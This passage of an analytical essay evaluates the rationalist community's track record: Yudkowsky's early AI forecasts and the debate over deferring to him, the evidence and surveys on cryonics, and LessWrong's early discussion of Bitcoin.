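The theory was supposed to come from Yudkowsky's paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which the institute put online in 2002 and which later became a chapter in a book on general AI. It describes a mind as having five layers: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Each layer is built from the one beneath it. Concepts, for example, are abstracted from the senses and combine into thoughts. A designer has to get every layer right. By 2005 Yudkowsky was telling potential recruits that he had a considerably deeper successor to the theory.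 He thought it might let the project manage with fewer people, though they would have to be brilliant, and he warned that even some people who had understood the paper on the first try weren't good enough. Garfinkel, who admits that he hasn't properly read the paper, thinks this body of work has had little clear use for AI.

Yudkowsky's picture of how AI would arrive had changed little by the time he debated Hanson in 2008. He still imagined a small team with a few deep insights, a scenario for which he borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement". When Hanson raised the possibility of economic output growing by a factor of 10²⁰ in a week, Yudkowsky said this sounded wrong except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He argued partly from the human genome, which fits in less than a gigabyte, and from the large difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees, whose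 brains have mostly the same architecture. These facts suggest that the program for a mind could be short. But Garfinkel points out that a short program may still need enormous computing power, and today's AI does. Hanson came closer on computing power and data, but he did not foresee deep learning either. He had praised Cyc, Lenat's later attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, an approach that now looks like a dead end.

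### The later dates of LessWrong's readers

Most people who joined the community later did not share Yudkowsky's early dates. A 2009 LessWrong survey asked readers when they expected the Singularity, and the median answer was 2067. Scott Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* covered 1,090 people, and the median had risen to 2080. A quarter of the answers were 2050 or earlier and a quarter were 2150 or later. The mean was useless because some people wrote enormous numbers. Alexander worried that an earlier question mentioning the year 2100 had influenced the answers, so he changed the question order after 104 responses, but the change made no significant difference. The 2012 survey asked the question again, but Alexander left the result out of his summary.

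A reader who analysed 822 of the 2011 responses found that people with stronger ties to LessWrong gave earlier dates for the Singularity and were more likely to give a date at all. The reader measured these ties by people's standing on the site, their reading of the Sequences and their time as members.

The survey is some evidence against a common explanation for Singularity forecasts, that people predict it will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law. The median respondent in 2011 was 25 years old and could expect to live until about 2061, nineteen years before the median forecast for the Singularity. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many respondents hoped that medicine would extend their lives. On average they gave about a 24% chance that someone already alive would reach the age of 1,000.

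LessWrong's readers were more cautious than many specialists. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* gives the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI as 2040 among 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI, and 2050 among 35 people at a 2011 Oxford event. A larger poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which AI Impacts also summarises, produced a combined median of 2040, though only 31% of the people they approached replied. The gap of thirty or forty years between these medians and the LessWrong readers' date is large, even though the polls were about human-level AI, which could come well before a Singularity, and people who attend conferences on general AI are likely to be optimistic about it.

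Some people at the institute were just as cautious. Carl Shulman, a researcher there, wrote in a LessWrong comment around the end of 2012 that his median estimate for roughly human-level AI was near the end of the century. When Yudkowsky asked him for a precise figure, Shulman averaged his last several predictions and got 2083. He expected hardware improvements to slow, and he had looked at how quickly software was improving at games, speech, vision and navigation. If those trends continued, computers would take decades to reach human performance at many tasks that seemed much easier than general intelligence. He added that his estimate was not very stable or solid.

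Yudkowsky was astonished. He wrote that if he believed this he would be hugely relieved and start worrying more about biological catastrophes and global warming. He also wrote that if AI arrived as late as 2120, he would have to conclude, among other things, that machine learning had plateaued and that nobody had solved protein folding. His instincts look better than Shulman's here. Months before the exchange, a neural network called AlexNet had won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and progress in vision and speech soon outpaced the old trends. Machine learning did not plateau, and it solved much of protein folding.

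Evidence from 2026 suggests that the community's typical member had by then moved too far towards late dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with close ties to the community, reported that spring that AI systems were getting better at long programming tasks faster than it had expected. Its two main forecasters now think that the length of the tasks these systems can handle doubles about every four months. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough by 2027 to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he expects the economy to take longer to adopt it and gives even odds that it will do so within ten years.

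Nobody can score the 2080 median yet, since the Singularity hasn't happened. If it comes in 2035, the institute's guess of 2008 will have been 27 years too early and the survey's median 45 years too late. But that comparison makes the institute's forecast look better than it was, because someone whose median was 2080 could still have given the 2030s a reasonable chance, whereas Yudkowsky had told Fehlinger to rely on the Singularity coming before 2025.

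### The argument over Garfinkel's post

These old forecasts became the subject of a public dispute in June 2022, when Garfinkel used them to argue that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. Yudkowsky had recently written that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel took the risk seriously but put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century in the low to middle single digits. He worried that newcomers were frightened by the prediction because it came from Yudkowsky, and did not know about his earlier ones.

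Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, strongly disliked the post. He compared using the 1999 nanotechnology forecast to digging up someone's school essays, and said much the same about the AI forecast from two years later. Yudkowsky's website asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. Habryka also pointed out that the institute had called its date "only a guess", heavily dependent on funding. He said 2005 to 2020 sounded like a range given with 70% confidence, and he didn't think it was a crazy one.

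The school-essay comparison is weak. Garfinkel replied that it is very unusual for someone of that age to decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, start an organisation to prevent it and spend years on it. He thought this showed impressive originality, but also a bias towards dramatic predictions. By 2001 the forecast came from an institute that was asking people for money. The cut-off also leaves out some evidence, since Yudkowsky repeated the range of 2005 to 2020 in January 2002 and was still recruiting for a very small team several years later.

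Disavowing a failed forecast may show that the forecaster has learned from it, though the forecast stays on his record. Habryka argued that readers should trust Yudkowsky more for disavowing his forecast than if he had blamed bad luck and said he would make the same prediction again. Garfinkel wanted an explicit account of what Yudkowsky had learned.

Habryka answered with a dialogue that Yudkowsky had published in late 2021. In it Yudkowsky accepts that the 1999 forecasts of "a certain teenaged futurist", his younger self, were plainly wrong. He dislikes people who make a mistake when young and then assume that nobody else could do better. He also excuses his younger self for not giving a probability distribution, because almost nobody did that in 1999. This excuse is poor, because his own plan from that period had put probabilities on the arrival of nanotechnology, and another commenter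 pointed out that Hanson had been writing about betting on scientific questions since 1990. Yudkowsky hardly explains in the dialogue why his dates were so early.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a different objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but wrote that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and that people with cleaner records had mostly avoided making big claims. Ngo thought readers should defer to Yudkowsky about which ideas to take seriously, after adjusting for his overconfidence. He also thought that effective altruists' movement towards Yudkowsky's views was stronger evidence than anything in the post. Garfinkel did not dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but replied that whether anyone should adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities was a separate question. He added that most people in the community already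 took AI risk seriously and now needed to know how large it was.

Ngo doubted that the exact probabilities changed many decisions. He argued that if Yudkowsky's estimates were twice as high as they should be, that would rarely matter to a grantmaker, because everything else was so uncertain. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave a counterexample. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, then preventing an engineered pandemic saves the future in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it does so in more than half of cases, so the same grant is worth at least 5,000 times as much. Ngo replied that it makes little sense to adopt one of Yudkowsky's numbers without the rest of his views, such as how little he expects most AI safety work to achieve. But Shah's example shows that funders can't ignore the difference between a high probability and near certainty.

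Garfinkel later conceded that he had formed his impression a few years earlier by reading old papers and mailing lists, and had then written down the first examples that came to mind. He regretted not explaining this, because readers needed it to judge how representative the examples were. He also said that he had not really argued for his main conclusion about deference, and that he might drop one of the more technical examples. He stood by the claim about bias. Other writers might look equally bad after the same treatment, and without that comparison the post can show that Yudkowsky made confident errors but not that he made more than his peers.

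### Scoring the date, the method and the direction

The institute's date was wrong, but how wrong depends on which statement is scored. Habryka reads the range of 2005 to 2020 as leaving a 30% chance for all other outcomes. If most of that was for later dates, the institute gave perhaps a 15% to 30% chance of no Singularity by 2020, which makes its error an ordinary miss. Yudkowsky's assurance to Fehlinger about 2025 was much worse, because he expressed almost no doubt.

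A lack of funding only partly excuses the prediction. The institute never had close to $100 million a year, and it stopped trying to build AI quickly once it took the dangers more seriously. But technology companies spent far more than $100 million a year on AI during the 2010s, and none had built a transhuman AI by 2020.

It is also hard for anyone to predict when AI will arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions and could not distinguish the experts' dates from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, which put the Singularity 25 years ahead, was therefore quite typical. His 2001 forecast of seven years was shorter than that range, and he made it after deciding that he personally knew how to build AI. To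 the institute's credit, two people there, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, assembled the predictions for the study.

Yudkowsky was less accurate about how AI would be built than about when. Large companies built today's AI by training neural networks on vast amounts of data, whereas he had expected a small team to design it layer by layer in a special programming language. In his 2000 plan, he specifically denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", but that phrase, with data added, roughly describes what worked. His best prediction, in the same plan, was that AI would become profitable as a tool for programmers and that an industry would grow up around it. Programming is now one of AI's most important uses. He abandoned this part of the plan when he decided that a private team would be enough.

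He deserves more credit for the general direction of his prediction, though it was less unusual than it now seems. A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists had already produced a median estimate of fifty years for human-level AI. It was more unusual to believe that AI would go far beyond human ability soon after reaching it, and that people should organise their lives around this. Bostrom, who moved in the same circles, held a more careful version of this belief. AI Impacts records that he argued in 1997 that superintelligence could plausibly arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, and that he added in 2008 that he did not put the chance above one half. That forecast could still prove correct, and Bostrom made it with much the same information, without claiming to know that superintelligence would arrive by 2010.

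The dated forecast did not include the warning that made the community famous. In his later writing, Yudkowsky mainly faulted his early plans for failing to account for how difficult and important it would be to make the AI safe.

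## Cryonics

Supporters of cryonics set no date for revival and accept that it may be centuries away, so nobody can yet show that they were wrong. Most of the dates forecast for nanotechnology and the Singularity, by contrast, have passed. In other ways, cryonics is easier to assess than most of the rationalist community's unusual positions, because LessWrong's surveys asked thousands of readers how likely they thought it was to work and whether they had signed up.

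### From legal death to liquid nitrogen

A cryonics team can start only after a doctor or nurse has pronounced the patient legally dead. Ideally, the team is already waiting nearby. It packs the body in ice and keeps the blood moving with chest compressions or a machine, so the brain gets some oxygen while it cools. Surgeons then connect tubes to the large blood vessels, wash out the blood and pump in a cryoprotectant, or medical antifreeze.

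Without the cryoprotectant, ice would draw water out of the cells and crush or tear them. With enough cryoprotectant, the tissue thickens as it cools and sets like glass at around −120°C without forming ice, a process called vitrification. Staff then store the body, or only the head, in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. The vessels are large vacuum flasks, so they need regular deliveries of nitrogen but no electricity.

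Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule that chemical reactions slow by half for every 10°C of cooling. By this rule, cooling from body temperature to that of liquid nitrogen, a drop of 233°C, slows them by a factor of about ten million. Twenty years in storage would then do roughly as much chemical damage as one minute at body temperature. If the organisation survives and keeps buying nitrogen, storage is easier than the other steps in cryonics.

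Nobody can reverse the procedure. Cryoprotectants are toxic at the concentrations needed, large organs can crack as they cool, and the patient still has whatever disease killed them. Supporters expect future technology to solve these problems by repairing the cells with something like Drexler's molecular machines or by scanning the brain and running it as a computer program.

The case for cryonics depends on two claims about the brain. The first is that memory and personality are stored in its physical structure, especially in which cells connect to which and how strongly, and not in electrical activity that stops at death. The second is that enough of this structure survives the procedure for someone to infer the original. Supporters consider a person irreversibly dead only when no possible technology could recover this information, which they call information-theoretic death.

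Ordinary medicine provides good evidence for the claim about structure. In some heart operations, surgeons cool patients until their circulation and the electrical activity of their brains stop, and the patients later wake up with their memories. One commenter called this strong evidence for cryonics, and another replied that refrigerating someone for a few minutes is very different from freezing them for decades. The reply is right, because the operations provide almost no evidence about how much structure survives the cryoprotectant and the deeper cooling.

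### The arguments for signing up

Yudkowsky's *You Only Live Twice* (2008) compares the brain to a hard drive. He argued that a specialist with a powerful microscope can still tell what was on a drive after it has been overwritten with zeros, so anyone who needs to be certain the data is gone should burn the drive. Similarly, he argued, filling someone with cryoprotectant and gradually cooling them "is not a secure way to erase a person".

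One commenter answered that specialists can't really do this, because the microscope doesn't show the order in which the drive wrote its data, and scanning a single disk would take more than a year. A bigger problem with the comparison is that engineers know exactly how a drive encodes information, but nobody knows which details of a brain cell they would need to recover a memory. Even a perfect comparison would only show that the chance of revival is above zero. Another commenter asked for positive evidence that the necessary information survives, and complained that without it the argument amounted to "you can't prove it won't work".

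Yudkowsky also answered the worry that a revived person would be only a copy. He argued that physics gives particles no individual identities, so it makes no sense to ask whether the revived brain has the same atoms. In his view, successful cryonics would preserve anything about a person that a night's sleep preserves. He added that readers who reject this could still sign up, because future doctors might put the original atoms back.

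Cryonics cost less than many people assumed. Yudkowsky paid $120 a year to the Cryonics Institute, a non-profit in Michigan, and $180 a year for life insurance. The policy would pay $250,000, of which the institute needed $50,000. He thought the low price made signing up such an easy decision that he used it as a test of rationality. He wrote that about a thousand people had signed up, a figure he later corrected to 1,400, and guessed that at most a quarter of them had done so for good reasons. He called that a high upper bound on how many people alive can reliably get such "massively overdetermined issues" right.

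That is a strange use of a bet that nobody had won. The post gives no probability that cryonics will work, and a low price makes the decision easy only if that probability is high enough. Yudkowsky went further in *Normal Cryonics* (2010), after an event where parents had signed up their children. He told parents who had not done so that he no longer believed their excuses, and wrote, "you're just a lousy parent".

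In 2009 Hanson listed ten things that would all have to go right, including the survival of civilisation, continuous storage, cheap scanning, and a simulated life good enough that the revived person would not prefer suicide. He gave nine of them an 80% chance each and the tenth, that scientists will have workable models of the relevant brain cells, a 50% chance. Multiplying them gives 0.8⁹ × 0.5 = 6.7%, or about 1 in 15.

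He then worked out what a 5% chance would be worth to someone earning $50,000 a year. He valued a year of life at twice that income, $100,000, and discounted each year after revival by 2%, which makes a very long life worth $100,000 ÷ 0.02 = $5 million. He halved this because people might only half identify with the revived version of themselves. A 5% chance of $2.5 million is worth $125,000, about the price of the most expensive cryonics at the time.

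This calculation starts discounting when the patient wakes up. If revival takes a century and the patient also discounts those hundred years at 2%, the chance is worth about $17,000, a third of what Yudkowsky's policy had to provide. Hanson can answer that patients don't experience the wait, so they have no reason to discount it. The *New York Times Magazine* reported in 2010 that his wife had a different objection to cryonics. A 2010 post on Econlib sided with Hanson if cryonics offered a 5% chance of ten more healthy years, but called it an undue burden on his family if it offered a 5% chance of "a mere computer simulation" and almost no chance of reviving Hanson himself.

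### What biologists objected to

Cryobiologists preserve cells, embryos and tissues at low temperatures, and most of them did not want to be associated with cryonics. In 1982 the Society for Cryobiology changed its rules to let it exclude people who froze the dead in the hope of reviving them. The society later called the practice speculation or hope, not science, because nobody knows how to revive a whole mammal after storage at such low temperatures.

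Supporters reply that cryobiologists ask whether tissue works after thawing, while cryonics requires only that enough information survive for later repair. This distinction is fair, and it makes the cryobiologists' failures less decisive. It also makes the claim much harder to test, because a brain that looks ruined today might still contain enough information for future technology to repair it.

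Jeff Kaufman's *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) quotes a LessWrong comment by a neuroscientist who specialised in the chemistry of synapses, the junctions where brain cells pass signals. The neuroscientist argued that much of a synapse's strength depends on the position, concentration and chemical state of its proteins, and that this information is "irretrievably lost" once the surrounding membrane distorts. The neuroscientist also argued that replacing the proteins one at a time would take thousands of years even with perfect robots, and that the remaining molecules would drift out of place in the meantime.

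The point about robots matters less if the goal is a computer simulation, because nobody would have to repair the original synapse. A scanner might also infer a synapse's strength from its size, which is a fairly good guide. But if the strengths depend on details that the procedure destroys, neither repair nor simulation will bring the person back.

Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who wants brain preservation to work, criticized the quality of the existing service. In 2010 he co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered prizes for preserving the synapses of a whole animal brain. He said the prize challenged Alcor, the other large American provider, and similar companies to "put up or shut up". In 2015 he wrote that they had failed to meet the prize's requirements for five years, even under ideal laboratory conditions, and that their results with real patients often looked far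 worse. He wanted them to stop selling the service until they could show that it worked in animals.

Delay after death makes preservation worse. Max Harms explains in *Nectome* (2026) that when the brain loses oxygen, the cells lining its smallest blood vessels swell and clots form, so the cryoprotectant can't get through. At normal temperatures this starts within a few minutes, and after fifteen minutes most of the brain is more or less permanently cut off. Harms, a MIRI researcher and lifelong cryonics enthusiast, thinks most patients wait more than a day. He gives a 15% chance that the typical patient's brain gets enough cryoprotectant in the regions that matter most.

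### Multiplying the chances

Supporters have been trying to calculate the odds that cryonics will work since at least 1989, when Steven Harris adapted the formula astronomers use to estimate the number of alien civilisations and got a range from 1 in 435 to 1 in 7 (*Cryonics*, 1989). Kaufman (2011) tried the same method in *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* because people at LessWrong meetups had told him the odds were 1 in 2 and a friend he respected had put them below 1 in a million, all without giving reasons.

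Kaufman listed 31 ways cryonics could fail and gave each a probability, assuming that none of the failures above it on the list had happened. For instance, a 50% chance that the technology for reading a frozen brain never arrives meant 50% if civilisation and the brain had both survived. He could then multiply the chances of avoiding each failure to estimate the overall chance of success.

| Stage | Some of the possible failures | Chance of success |
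|---|---|---|
| Preserving the patient | Sudden death, mistakes, a process that loses too much | 13.7% |
| Keeping the patient frozen | War, new laws, bankruptcy | 19.9% |
| Reviving the patient | No technology, no interest, too expensive | 6.8% |
| Anything else | Unknown | 95% |

Multiplying the last column gives a chance of revival of about 0.18%, or 1 in 567. Kaufman estimated he would pay up to $10,000 a year for certain revival, so this chance was worth about $18 a year to him. Cryonics cost about $300 a year, so he would have needed odds of at least 1 in 33.

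Hanson and Kaufman differed mainly about the chance that cryonics would succeed. At Kaufman's odds of 1 in 567, even Hanson's higher valuation of life, $2.5 million, would make cryonics worth only about $4,400, far less than any provider charged. At Hanson's odds of 1 in 15, Kaufman would have valued cryonics at $670 a year and should have bought it.

Yudkowsky and others object that dividing an outcome into many steps makes it look less likely than it is. People hesitate to write 99%, even for a step that will almost certainly go well. If someone gives 90% to each of 31 steps when the right figure is 97%, the final answer is 4% instead of 39%. People also forget that later steps become easier if the earlier ones succeeded. Ralph Merkle's *Will Cryonics Work?* warns that steps which look independent are often closely related. For example, if a cryonics organisation survives, civilisation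 must have survived too. Merkle puts the chance of success at 85% or higher, but only if the patient is well preserved, nanotechnology arrives and the future is not a dystopia.

A list of steps can also leave out other routes to revival. Kaufman considered only revival by simulation, so on his list a ban on simulations would rule out revival for every patient, even if doctors could repair the original brain. He had thought about biological repair but judged it too impractical to matter.

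The objection has some force against Kaufman, but less than it first seems to. He defined his probabilities so that related failures would not count twice. His four entries for "other" failures look excessive, but removing all of them only improves the odds to 1 in 147, still much too low for him to buy cryonics. A commenter named Jim sorted the 31 failures into eight groups, called the result "wildly, wildly pessimistic" and got a 29% chance of success. His answer was higher because he gave different probabilities, such as a 30% chance of an insurmountable technical obstacle where Kaufman's figures implied 90%. Grouping the failures did not change Kaufman's total.

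Estimating the overall chance directly can also go wrong, because it is easy to forget a possible failure that a list would have included. Hanson cited research in which people who estimated an overall event directly did better than people who estimated its parts, though he added that this was not quite the same as multiplying conditional probabilities.

In December 2012, Kaufman got five other people from a LessWrong meetup to answer his questions on a bus home from New York. Their estimates of the chance that cryonics would work ranged from 2% to 65%, and his own had fallen to 1 in 1,500. They disagreed most about whether the current process preserves enough of the brain. Kelly put the chance that it doesn't at 0%, while Kaufman put it at 95%, up from 50% the year before, chiefly because of the neuroscientist's comment. That change alone cut his estimate of success by a factor of ten. Examining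 preserved brains would therefore do more to improve the estimate than adding more steps to the list.

The history of cryonics organisations allows a rough estimate of the risk of bankruptcy. An early Californian group froze its first patient in 1967 and had let its patients thaw by 1979. In 2013 a commenter added its 12 years to the 73 that Alcor and the Cryonics Institute had together completed without such a failure, which gives one failure in 85 years of operation. At that rate, an organisation has about a 30% chance of lasting a century. The estimate leaves out other early groups that failed, but those groups often relied on relatives to keep paying, whereas the surviving organisations collect the money in advance.

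### Who believed and who bought

Scott Alexander used LessWrong's 2013 survey to test whether long exposure to the site made people gullible about cryonics. He compared 93 newcomers, who had used the site for less than six months and had no karma (points from other users' votes), with 134 experienced members, who had used it for over two years and had more than 1,000 karma. On average, the newcomers gave a frozen person a 21% chance of revival, and none had signed up for cryonics. The experienced members gave 15%, and 13% had signed up. The 2012 survey showed the same pattern, with average estimates of 15% and 12%.

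Alexander concluded that experienced members were more sceptical but also more willing to act on a small chance of a huge benefit. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, pointed out that the averages could hide two different groups. *LessWrong and cryonics*, an analysis on Gwern's website, reports his finding that experienced members who had signed up gave an average of 26%, compared with 12% for those who had not. So most of the sceptics who pulled down the average had not signed up.

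Porter's figures weaken Alexander's explanation, but they also show that even the buyers, on average, gave cryonics only a 26% chance of working. That was not much higher than the newcomers' 21%, so belief alone can't explain the large gap in sign-ups. Money, age and friends who had already signed up may explain some of it. The experienced group included only about 17 buyers, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

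The same analysis pools 3,920 survey responses from 2009 to 2014. People's estimates of the probability that cryonics would work had a correlation of 0.27 with how close they were to signing up. The correlation between karma and signing up was only 0.06, which doesn't fit well with the idea that LessWrong's training made people sign up.

Later surveys found similar odds. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* reports that the most common answer in 2014 was 10%. The median was 7% among respondents older than 26 and 12% among younger ones. The question asked about an average person frozen today and told respondents to assume that no global catastrophe would destroy civilisation first. Without that assumption, their estimates must have been lower, and much lower for those who expected AI to kill everyone.

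In 2023 the most confident group was people who meant to sign up but had not got round to it, with a median of 30%. The median was 17.5% among people who had signed up, 10% among those considering it and 5% among those with no interest. In 2008 Yudkowsky noticed that he knew more people who planned to sign up soon than people who had done it, and he suspected that more people had died while putting it off than cryonics organisations had ever preserved.

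Most of the community never signed up for cryonics. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey*, 47 of 2,565 respondents (under 2%) had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. They were still a surprisingly large share of the roughly 2,500 people signed up worldwide. In the same survey, 252 of 1,766 people listed Less Wrong's interest in cryonics as one of their major frustrations with the site.

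In a survey of Astral Codex Ten readers in the early 2020s, 45 out of about 2,550 had signed up, again under 2%. Their median estimate of the chance that an average patient would wake up was 1%. Asked for the strongest reason against signing up, 32% chose the lack of scientific evidence, 24% the cost and 15% the fear of waking up in a bad condition.

These readers estimated the parts and the whole separately, and the results were inconsistent. The geometric mean of their estimates (an average suited to multiplication) was 2.95% for a current procedure preserving the necessary information in an ideal case, and 3.2% for the organisation keeping the patient safe for long enough. Multiplied together, these give less than 0.1%, before counting the chance that anyone invents a way to revive people. Yet their geometric mean for the overall chance was 0.87%, about nine times as high, so they were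 either too pessimistic about the parts or too optimistic about the whole.

### What researchers have learned since

The best evidence for preservation came from a method that the existing cryonics organisations did not use. Aurelia Song and Greg Fahy, at the company 21st Century Medicine, first pumped glutaraldehyde through the brain to fix the tissue in place by binding its proteins together. They could then add cryoprotectant with less distortion of the cells, and cool the brain for storage. The method won the Brain Preservation Foundation's small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit brain and its large-mammal prize in 2018 with a pig brain. The judges used electron microscopes to check whether they could trace the connections between cells.

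This method chemically fixes the brain, so warming it up could not revive it. The prizes therefore strengthen the case for simulation, or for some very advanced repair, far more than the case for reviving the original tissue. They also can't establish that a visible wiring pattern contains a person's memories.

In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists about memory and brain preservation. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through its pattern of connections and their strengths, though they disagreed about which physical details matter. The median estimate was about a 40% chance that someone could create a working emulation from a brain preserved with Song and Fahy's method, and individual answers varied widely. One of the three researchers runs a European cryonics company, and neuroscientists willing to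 answer such questions may be unusually sympathetic to the idea. Even so, the 40% estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that informed scientists think the idea is absurd. However, the estimate applies to a well-preserved brain, not to the typical patient in Alcor's storage.

Song's company, Nectome, now sells the fixation method for humans. Nectome's March 2026 announcement, *Less Dead*, claims to preserve every synapse and nearly every protein in the body, for storage at −32°C. The procedure has to begin within twelve minutes of death, so Nectome accepts only terminally ill customers who plan ahead and use legal assisted dying. The supporting experiments used pigs. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) noted that they had appeared only in a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, and called claims of future revival "highly speculative".

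Nectome has an obvious interest in the result, but it has let outsiders check some of its work. Nectome's *Nullius in Verba* (2026) describes these checks. An earlier independent review led the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has close ties to the rationalist community, to provide Nectome with about half a million dollars. Harms flew to Oregon to meet the team and bought two preservations at an early price of $20,000 each, but warned that the business might fail. Some members of the community are still betting on preservation, but on a different procedure from the one Yudkowsky urged his readers to buy.

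If good preservation must start within twelve minutes, as Nectome says, then most existing patients were preserved too late, and those whose preservation began a day late have probably lost a great deal of brain structure. Song says that traditional methods damage the brain even in ideal conditions, because cryoprotectant without fixative shrinks the cells. She concedes that a superintelligence might reconstruct the original structure, but doubts that anyone can know whether the necessary information survives.

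Other researchers have improved the prospects for reviving living tissue. A German team vitrified thin slices of adult mouse hippocampus, a brain region needed to form memories, and found that after rewarming the cells could again send signals and strengthen their synapses. A reader commenting on *Less Dead* puts recovery at about 70% of normal function and says whole brains recovered much less consistently. A slice is far easier to preserve than a human brain because the cryoprotectant can soak in from both sides and the tissue cools and warms almost evenly.

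Whole organs have survived vitrification too. In the comments on his *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman pointed to a rabbit kidney that researchers had vitrified, rewarmed and transplanted into a rabbit, and that then kept the animal alive. In 2023 a University of Minnesota team reported storing vitrified rat kidneys for up to 100 days. The team filled the kidneys' blood vessels with iron oxide particles, then heated the particles with a magnetic field so that each organ warmed quickly and evenly, which prevents cracks and new ice. Five rats received these kidneys in place of their own, and all five survived the 30-day study. But a kidney can lose many cells and still filter blood, whereas restoring a brain's function would not help the patient if the old memories were lost.

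Cryonics has remained rare. Harms estimates that Alcor and the Cryonics Institute have each preserved about 250 people in some fifty years, and that all providers together preserve fewer than 50 a year. Estimates of how many living people have signed up range from about 2,000 to 2,500.

### An unresolved bet

Nobody has revived a cryonics patient or shown that revival is impossible, so the bet is still undecided. The absence of revivals is almost no evidence either way, because both sides expected it. Members who gave cryonics a 10% or 15% chance of working acknowledged that signing up was a long shot. Yudkowsky is easier to criticize, because he treated the decision as obvious and refusal as a moral failing while the main scientific question was still open.

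Later evidence has made it more likely that some procedure can preserve what matters, but less likely that the ordinary emergency procedure did so for most people who received it. This is better for young members than for patients already in storage, because the methods might improve before the young members die. Yudkowsky was 29 when he wrote *You Only Live Twice* and could expect to live another fifty years. His early membership fees covered him in case he died young, but he did not need to rely on the 2008 procedure for the rest of his life.

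The most useful experiment would be to train animals on different tasks, preserve their brains and ask researchers who don't know which animal learned what to work it out from the tissue. Success would be strong evidence that preserved structure contains memories. Reviving a small mammal from vitrified storage with its training intact would support biological revival even more strongly. The odds of revival would fall sharply if neuroscientists found that memories depend on a molecular detail that every preservation method destroys. For patients already in storage, the odds would fall nearly as much if scans or samples showed that the cryoprotectant never reached large parts of their brains. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute could look for this now.

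## Bitcoin and other cryptocurrency

According to Scott Alexander's *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018), a bitcoin cost 91 cents when LessWrong's readers first discussed it in early 2011 and about $11,600 when he wrote. This is the community's most successful tip outside AI. But few of the people who read the tip made much money from it, and the reasoning behind it would also have justified buying many worthless things.

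Bitcoin is digital money that no bank or government controls. Computers around the world keep copies of a ledger of every payment. Some of them, called miners, compete to add the next block of payments by making enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. The winner receives new coins, originally 50 per block. The software will never create more than 21 million coins. Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, circulated the design in 2008 and released the software in January 2009.

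### Two people who heard first

Wei Dai, who had proposed a kind of digital money called b-money in 1998, was one of the first people Nakamoto contacted. Dai posted on the Extropians list, then on SL4, and from 2009 on LessWrong, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. The *Wei Dai/Satoshi Nakamoto 2009 Bitcoin emails* show Nakamoto writing to him in August 2008 to ask when he had published the b-money proposal, so that the Bitcoin paper could cite it. Dai supplied the date and said he would send any comments he had on the draft, but he never sent any. Nakamoto wrote again in January 2009 to say the software was ready, and Dai did nothing with it for two years. He later explained that he hadn't looked into creating money with Bitcoin because nobody could have made large profits by creating money in b-money.

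Hal Finney, another Extropian, tried the software as soon as it came out. In a January 2009 email, which appears in the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *Cryptography Mailing List*, he worked out what a coin would be worth if Bitcoin took over the world's payments. He put the world's household wealth at $100 trillion to $300 trillion, which came to about $10 million for each of 20 million coins. Producing coins cost a few cents of computing time, so the payoff would be something like 100 million to 1, and he asked whether the odds against success were really that long.

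Finney mined several blocks and then stopped. In the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *Bitcoin and Me*, he explains that mining made his computer run hot and the fan noise bothered him. Each block he gave up would have earned him 50 coins, worth about $580,000 at the early 2018 price. He kept the coins he had. According to his obituary, *Hal Finney, Cryptographer and Bitcoin*, his family sold some of them to pay for his care when he had the nerve disease ALS, and a cryonics team froze his body after he died.

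The two members closest to Bitcoin's origin knew about it years before anyone else on LessWrong, and Finney had worked out the argument for taking a chance on it, but neither treated it as an exceptional opportunity.

### The advice on LessWrong

The tip appeared on LessWrong in February 2011 in a post called "Making Money With Bitcoin". The writer, posting as Clippy, pretended to be an AI that cared only about paperclips, a standard character in the community's thought experiments. Clippy wrote that it had found a way to make money without a bank account or social security number, and asked why no human had mentioned it.

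In reply, Gwern estimated that Bitcoin had a 0 to 0.1% chance of replacing a decent-sized national currency, which would make each coin worth "upwards of $10,000". To be careful, he halved the price to $5,000 and took the middle of his range, 0.05%. He concluded that a coin was worth $25 to him.

He had mistakenly multiplied $5,000 by 0.005, but 0.05% is 0.0005, so the right answer was $2.50. At about a dollar each, the coins still looked cheap, but by a factor of two or three instead of twenty-five.

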